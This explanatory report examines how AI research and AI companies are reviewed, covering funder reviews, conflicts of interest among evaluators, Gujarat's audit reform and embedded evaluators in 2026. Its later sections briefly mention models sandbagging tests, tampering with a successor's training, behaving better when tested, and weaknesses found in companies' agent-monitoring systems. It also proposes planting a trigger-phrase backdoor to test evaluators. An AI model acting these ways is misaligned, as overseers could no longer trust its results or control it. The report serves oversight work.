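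Open Philanthropy sent each of the four MIRI papers to two of its four technical advisers. The advisers included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. One of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. The fifth result got no external review because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

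The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper on software that checks proofs, the only one of the five that MIRI had published in conference proceedings. The foundation thought the output as a whole was about what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that the problems mattered much. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

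In a public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable. Its director, Nate Soares, had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered the criticisms point by point. To a reviewer who thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", he replied that they deliberately looked for questions that suited no existing field. He agreed that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. But attempts to combine their methods had led to a much more general method, logical induction, which was the confidential fifth result. The external reviewers had not seen this result, which MIRI considered its best work, when they judged some of the groundwork for it.

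The review led Open Philanthropy to recommend a grant of $500,000 to MIRI instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave that much partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the risks of AI before most people took them seriously. A small part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review, a practice other donors could copy.

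Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, after MIRI had published its work on logical induction and an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed it very favourably. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant. MIRI has since moved most of its effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

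The advisers' doubts about relevance now look fairly well founded, because deep learning has produced all of today's most capable AI systems. Soares would not have accepted that this made the research pointless, because he doubted that anyone could make a very capable system safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning. The reviewers could assess the mathematics, but whether the work was worth doing depended on a forecast about AI that nobody could check at the time.

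### Ethics review beyond human subjects

Universities and hospitals have ethics boards that review research on people. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review* that many of these reviews look only at risks to participants because they grew out of the history of medical experiments on vulnerable people. Under American federal rules, the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

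Most AI research therefore gets little or no ethics review. If Alder Lab, the imaginary group that published people's chatbot conversations, had taken its study to a board, the board would have asked whether the volunteers had agreed to publication. But if Alder trained a model on public text to be as persuasive as possible, the study would have no participants, so the board would probably have nothing to review, even if fraudsters could use the model.

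Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Researchers who apply to certain grant programmes, including one for AI, write a statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they finish this process. According to Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the first panel included anthropologists, historians, philosophers and doctors as well as computer scientists.

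*Ethics and Society Review*, from CASBS, the Stanford centre that administers the scheme, reports surveys and interviews with researchers who had been through it. All of them were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, dual use (when someone could use the work to cause harm) and datasets that represented some groups badly.

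The sample was small, probably about 26 people, judging by the 95% confidence interval of 87% to 100% for the first result. The 58% was therefore probably 15 people, with an interval of 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging their own behaviour, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. The figures show that scientists will put up with this kind of review, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

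After running the scheme for five years, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues urged the US National Science Foundation, in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, to promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking. A small lab outside a university could ask a donor to hold back a grant in the same way until someone from another field has read the lab's statement. The statement would still leave out any harm that nobody foresaw at the start of the project.

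### Who paid for FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and many of them didn't know about OpenAI's support. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

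In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that "we should have negotiated harder" for permission to tell contributors.

Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI to contributors, but its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that it had always been free to tell them an AI company was paying. It told only those who asked. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. That set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score of 25%, so Epoch AI had not yet been able to check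 the score itself.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without breaking its promise, by testing many experimental versions of a model on the problems and developing whichever did best. Its competitors had no such opportunity. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine. But the mathematicians had lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI in this way.

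Epoch AI changed its rules, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, promised in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the group would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, tell every contributor about industry funding and name the funders before releasing anything.

Epoch AI has continued to work for AI companies. Its *Funders* page lists projects in 2026 for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI also discloses there that it invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks. The page gives the size of most donations, such as $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not what the companies paid, so readers can't work out how much Epoch AI depends on them.

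### Somewhere to complain

The contractor's complaint got results because it embarrassed Epoch AI in public. Most people would prefer to raise concerns less publicly, especially if they want to keep working in a small field. At FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, employees who suspect illegal or dishonest conduct can report it to their supervisor, the chief executive or any board member. The policy, published in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, bans retaliation against those who report in good faith.

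A complaints route can uncover things that no referee would see, such as invented data or a grant spent on something else, but only if somebody notices the problem and trusts the person who hears the complaint. FAR.AI's policy is written for employees, so it might not cover a contractor in the position of the FrontierMath mathematicians. In a group of ten friends, everyone who could hear a complaint may also be close to the person it concerns. A fiscal sponsor can help. For example, *Governance*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that the institute is part of a larger charity, Rethink Priorities, and answers to its board.

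### Rules for dealing with AI companies

Groups that test AI companies' models have published some of the most detailed rules on money. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, takes no payment from those developers. Apollo Research, which also tests models for dangerous behaviour, thinks companies should pay, and sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

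| | METR | Apollo Research | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | None | Market rates, never dependent on the result | Market rates where practical, up to 10% of annual revenue |
| Gifts and computing credits | Uses significant free tokens (credits for running models), but takes no donations from employees of leading AI companies | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates; the published rules don't mention credits | The consulting policy doesn't mention credits |
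| Shares and other personal interests | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Staff with a financial interest in a company sit out its evaluation | The consulting policy has no rule on staff shareholdings |
| Publishing | Companies could withhold confidential evidence from its 2026 risk report but had no editorial control | Redacts sensitive information and refuses work that would misrepresent its results | Can publish anything that isn't confidential, and won't sign away its right to comment on public models |

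METR doesn't have to worry about losing a paying client, but it relies on donations to offer competitive pay. Its founder, Barnes, has written that it has to compete with the leading AI companies on pay because it needs to hire people who might otherwise work there. METR also relies on those companies for free tokens and access to models, so a company that disliked a report could make the next one harder to write.

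Apollo Research and FAR.AI have a reasonable case for charging. If a charity tests a rich company's product for free, its donors are subsidising the company. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most obvious temptation to favour the client, although the client can still hire somebody else next time. If that happened to FAR.AI, its cap would limit the loss to $500,000 on revenue of $5 million, for example.

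A company can also depend on its evaluator. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds software for examining AI models and has its own independence policy. It reported in *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* that developers had used its systems to help align models such as Claude 4. This gives Transluce useful experience with how AI companies work, but also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

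Published policies don't tell outsiders everything. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of secrecy.

A small group may do better with a simpler rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy accepts no money from for-profit organisations. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, accepts gifts from companies but reports them. Its *Financial Transparency* lists access to ChatGPT and Codex, worth an estimated $120,000, that OpenAI donated in March 2026. Outside readers of a MATS paper can take that donation into account.

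### A year of checks for ten people

Open Philanthropy's review would take too long for a small lab to repeat every year. Dewey's 100 hours and a day-long meeting of seven people come to about 156 hours, not counting the reviewers' reading or MIRI's time. A lab could get some of the same benefits from a much smaller set of checks. The hours below are rough estimates for a lab that starts four projects a year.

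| Check | Hours a year | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every funder, donated credit and contractual limit on publishing, and send the list to contributors before they start | 4 | A sponsor that contributors don't know about |
| Have someone who didn't work on the year's main result rerun it from the released code, with an AI model checking the code and data first | 24 | Bugs, missing steps and lucky results |
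| Ask two outside researchers to spend two days each on the lab's most important work, then publish their reviews and a reply | 32 | Weak research, or good research on a question that doesn't matter |
| Write a page on the possible harms of each project and discuss it with someone from another field | 12 | Harms to people who aren't in the study |
| Name someone outside the lab to receive complaints | 8, if there are few | Misconduct by the people in charge |

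This adds up to 80 hours, or about 0.5% of ten people's working year. If the lab had to pay the outside reviewers $100 an hour, their 32 hours would cost $3,200.

The lab shouldn't choose the two reviewers alone, because it would be tempted to pick friends. It could propose six names and let its main donor choose two. The donor could also hold back the last tenth of its grant until the reviews and the lab's reply are public. If the lab's best result is still confidential, the reviewers could read it after signing a confidentiality agreement, an option MIRI's external reviewers never had.

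## What makes an outside reviewer independent?

If a donor picks a small lab's two reviewers, the lab can't fill both places with friends. But a reviewer might still hope to work at the lab one day, or the lab might refuse to publish the review. Independence has at least six parts:

- Who chooses the reviewer? A lab will tend to choose someone it finds reasonable, and lenient people often seem reasonable.
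- Who pays? A fee that depends on the verdict is an obvious problem, but so is the hope of more work next year.
- Who sets the questions? A reviewer who may examine only a finished model can't report that its developers skipped half the planned tests.
- Who controls publication? A lab can bury a bad review, delay it or release only the flattering pages.
- Who can end the arrangement? Reviewers may soften a report if the lab could respond by getting rid of them.
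- Where does the reviewer hope to work next? Someone who wants a job at the lab has a reason to be polite, even if somebody else pays for the review.

A reviewer can have some of these without the others. The lawyers who investigated Sam Altman's dismissal, for example, saw many of OpenAI's documents, but the public saw only a summary of their findings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on reviewer independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports the readings to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original scheme, the plant hired and paid the firm.

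The court had tried to prevent cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

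Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one for 2009 and 2010. The new system changed four things:

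1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They usually came within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

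Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where someone inventing a number might put it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

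The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mainly from cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

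The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. Part of the reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still write whatever the plant wanted, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per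 plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state. Software now makes the assignments, so neither the plant nor the regulator can pick a friendly auditor.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories used to. A government could copy Gujarat's reform by making large developers pay into a common fund and assigning each one an evaluator at random. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a more popular proposal, in which the government licenses private verifiers and developers choose among them. That could reproduce Gujarat's old problem, since licensed verifiers would still compete to please the companies they judged.

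The article favors compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money. This should work well for harms an insurer can afford to cover. But an insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $500 billion, so it has less reason to study the worst risks.

A random draw also needs enough qualified candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems or work on testing methods, has twelve members, and they don't all do the same kind of work. If only three groups can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them used to advise the model's developer, the draw is between the other two. Evaluators need time to learn a company's systems. For complicated audits, Duflo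 and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

Back-checks, or repeat measurements by a second team, would be harder to use for AI models. Two teams measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers, and the law sets a limit on emissions. Fortune (2026) points out that the companies building AI models also decide what counts as passing a safety test. Two honest evaluators could disagree about how dangerous the same model is, with no legal limit to settle the matter.

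Some of an evaluator's work can still be checked. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model or confirm that the first team reported every test it ran. For the parts that depend on judgement, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which someone secretly changes what is being inspected to see whether the inspector reports the change. An official could plant a flaw in a copy of a model, perhaps by training it to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and make part of the evaluator's pay depend on finding the flaw. This would reveal lazy or dishonest evaluators, but it would provide little evidence about flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

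Honest reports also had an effect in Gujarat because the regulator used them. It could have a plant's water or electricity cut off, and about one plant in ten had been penalised this way in the year before the experiment. If no official can penalise an AI company over a bad report, more truthful evaluators may inform the public better without changing what the company does.

### Four panels that companies created

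Several technology companies have set up outside panels to review their own conduct. The table compares four of them.

| Panel | Powers | Money | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016–2018 | See almost anything at DeepMind Health, hire experts and publish | £50,000 a year from DeepMind; members unpaid at first | Ended when Google absorbed the business |
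| Google's AI ethics council, 2019 | Advise | Google announced no budget for it | Google cancelled it after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Advise, and be consulted before certain decisions | No endowment of its own | Nine members resigned together |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Overrule Meta on individual posts; recommend changes to its rules | $280 million that Meta committed to a trust in 2019 and 2022 | Still had serving members in July 2026 |

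#### DeepMind Health

DeepMind Health worked with British hospitals on apps and medical research. DeepMind expected people to worry about a Google company handling patients' records, so it invited nine prominent outsiders to watch over the work. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said in its first report that its members had signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire any expert without asking. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year. They hired a security firm to inspect everything from the code to the data centre, and published its findings in full, including a few minor failings.

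The panel's main test concerned the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals that had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test an app that alerted doctors to kidney injuries. While the data protection regulator was investigating, the panel commissioned its own legal opinion at DeepMind's expense. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, Huppert, a former MP who chaired the panel, says he doesn't think DeepMind knew which lawyers the panel had hired until afterwards. The opinion concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. In July 2017 the regulator ruled that the Royal Free had. The regulator had no financial tie to DeepMind and reached a similar view, which makes the panel's conclusion less suspect even though DeepMind paid for its work.

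The panel then lost some of its independence. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), members agreed to take £6,157 a year each and to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Paying members was sensible, because otherwise only people who could afford to work for nothing could serve. But the panel also agreed that DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, so an executive whose work the panel reviewed could now reject its recruits.

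In the same June 2018 report, the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to break its promises. It recommended finding a way to make those promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Five months later, in *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced that the team behind the kidney app was moving to Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patients' data but did not mention the panel.

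The reorganisation ended the panel after two and a half years, and Huppert writes that neither of the teams that took over the work has used anything equivalent. The panel had no confidentiality agreements, which left it free to publish whatever it learned, but he came to see a drawback in this. DeepMind could tell the panel about its own affairs, but nobody could tell it about plans at Alphabet that were covered by such agreements, including any that might close the panel.

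#### Google and Axon

Google announced an eight-member council on the ethics of AI on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council's only test was over its membership, which Google had chosen itself. Google might have had less trouble if people outside the company had nominated the members, though employees might have objected to a conservative member anyway.

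Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, listened to its ethics board for several years. In 2019, for example, it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, according to a statement by departing members quoted by AI News.

A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in places where mass shootings might happen. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement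 of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that they had done so for a time.

Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations probably stopped the plan when the board's vote had not, because they embarrassed the company in public. But members can resign only once, so those nine were no longer on the board to object when Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

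#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board much stronger protection. The Board's money sits in a trust that Meta cannot revoke, and the trustees, not Meta, can remove members. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. It can reject the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules, but it must reply to them publicly. The Board isn't completely separate from Meta, because Meta appointed the first trustees and co-chairs, and those co-chairs helped choose the other members.

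The Facebook Oversight Board's best-known case came in 2021, after Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely over the attack on the US Capitol. The Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave its length open, and gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty. The Board made Facebook justify and change its decision, but Facebook still chose the new penalty, a two-year suspension.

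The limits of the Board's power became clearer in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. The Board couldn't block these changes, because its binding rulings apply to individual posts, but it later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily. The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, a summary of a critical study, calls the Board's early record a "tremendous missed opportunity".

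People who have served on the Oversight Board think AI companies can learn from it. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) discussed this in July in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. In September, Suzanne Nossel, who joined the Board in 2021, wrote about independent oversight of AI in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, which appears in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*. Her title alludes to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens so that he couldn't steer towards them.

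Meta limited its own control over the Board's funding, membership and decisions on individual posts, but remained free to set its own policies. An AI company could copy the funding and membership arrangements fairly easily by putting ten years of a panel's budget into a trust and letting outsiders choose the members. Binding rulings would be harder to copy. The Board usually judges a post that anyone can read, after Meta has already acted, while an AI safety panel would have to judge confidential systems before their release, perhaps within days. The panel might also have the power to stop one model but no say over whether the company builds a more dangerous one next.

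### Evaluators who share funders

Many groups that evaluate AI models are charities that no AI company created. AI companies began admitting embedded evaluators in 2026, and the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how this should work. The letter asked companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the forum's own members meet that standard.

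Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He cites Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and he helped found a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman traces much of the money behind these organisations to the effective altruism movement. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

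Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict, and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the oil industry's inspectors. He thinks routing the money through a charity would reassure few of them.

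The links go back at least to Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, when Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both among the foundation's advisers. But they don't show that anyone's findings were wrong. In any small field, most people have worked with or for one another, and Bak-Coleman doesn't compare AI evaluation with other specialised fields to see whether its links are unusually dense. The Gujarat researchers could count false reports because they had back-checks. Nobody has a comparable count for AI evaluators, so their defenders can't show that the links are harmless either.

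It is also unclear which way these links would bias a report. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic might be too lenient with the company. One whose donors worry about human extinction might exaggerate that danger, or spend so much time on it that nobody tests whether a model treats disabled job applicants fairly.

The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that expertise is scarce. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable models learned how at an AI company or at a charity that these donors support. If a rule excluded them all, the remaining evaluators might be independent but miss a dangerous flaw. It makes more sense to disclose conflicts and limit them, as METR's and Apollo Research's rules already require.

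These rules work best when only one person has a conflict of interest. If an evaluator owns shares in OpenAI, a colleague can take over, but this is much less useful when the colleague has the same donors, training and friends. Bak-Coleman expects people to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This stops a donor from profiting personally, but a charity that owns the shares still has more to give away if the company thrives.

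Shared training also makes agreement between evaluators less informative. Suppose each of three evaluators misses a certain kind of flaw one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they learned the same methods and tend to miss the same flaws, the chance could be close to 20%. Three favourable reports would look the same to the public in both cases.

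Disclosure also covers past jobs better than future ones. A researcher can list her former employers, but researchers don't disclose which jobs they hope to get. An evaluation group could bar its staff from joining a company for two years after assessing it. Because AI companies pay so well, some good candidates would then turn down jobs at the group. The group could offer higher salaries to compensate, but the extra money might come from the same few donors.

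Changing who funds evaluators would help more than adding another disclosure form. A levy on AI companies, paid into a fund they don't control, could support evaluators who don't depend on a particular donor. Governments can also employ evaluators directly, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, but a government can redirect people who depend on it, as the minister's letter to the Alan Turing Institute shows. Using several kinds of funder would at least make it less likely that every evaluator has the same reason to overlook problems.

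In the meantime, evaluators could ask people outside their field to help set the questions. A nuclear inspector, a hospital statistician and a fraud investigator might know little about language models, but they would notice different gaps in a test plan. The specialists could still run the tests.

Evaluators could also test whether their links damage public trust, instead of guessing what a reasonable outsider would think. They could give the same risk report to two randomly chosen groups of readers, show one group Bak-Coleman's map as well, and ask both how much they trust the findings. If the group that saw the map trusted the findings much less, the links would count as a serious conflict under METR's own test, even if the report was entirely accurate.

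## How much can outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can judge only what a company lets it see. Until recently, companies usually showed evaluators only a new model in the last weeks before its release. In 2026 several companies began admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can look at how it trains, tests and uses its models. But the company can keep much of the evidence out of their reports.

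### Why testing the finished model comes too late

OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some groups could try versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. But under the contract excerpts published with the article, testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and all output from unreleased models was confidential.

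These tests take place late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers can arise much earlier, while the company is using the model internally. For example, a model might tamper with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

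The attack on Hugging Face supports Apollo's argument. It happened during internal testing, so an evaluator who waited for the finished model would have started work after the damage was done. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before their release.

METR has since tried several ways of evaluating AI systems earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In March, a METR staff member finished three weeks of testing attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI and also found weaknesses. Testing a finished model would have missed these weaknesses because they were in the monitoring systems.

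Companies still have finished models tested. For example, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. These tests help show what customers and criminals will be able to do with a model.

### What companies promised in September 2026

As details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators. Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Several companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company can work with an evaluator while showing it little.

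"Employee-like" is also a loose standard, since a receptionist and a head of safety are both employees. An open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposed a stricter one. Its more than 100 signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked for at least the following:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
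- **Variety.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and protect only a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection.** Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
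- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Leaders of several evaluation groups, including the chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter, so some signatories were asking for better terms for themselves. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. The letter also recommends AEF-1, the forum's earlier standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, adopted it early.

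OpenAI published its own principles four days later. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the conditions, and whether training rewarded models for deception. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

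Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

### Five agreements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

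OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. They are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Agreement | People and time | What they examine | Publishing and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's work, including how much AI is speeding up its research | METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic has no veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
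| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers using Goodfire's own platform | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |
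| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, one agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, then OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's general principles allow time for fixes and requests for redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

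Evaluators have become much freer to publish since 2025. OpenAI's older contracts required its written approval for any publication. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews as recently as the spring of 2026. In October, Anthropic gave up that power over the embedded team's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

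The evaluators have different policies on charging AI developers. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR doesn't charge developers either, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo's rules allow it to charge.

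Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count its presence as outside scrutiny until it publishes something critical.

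### Talking to staff

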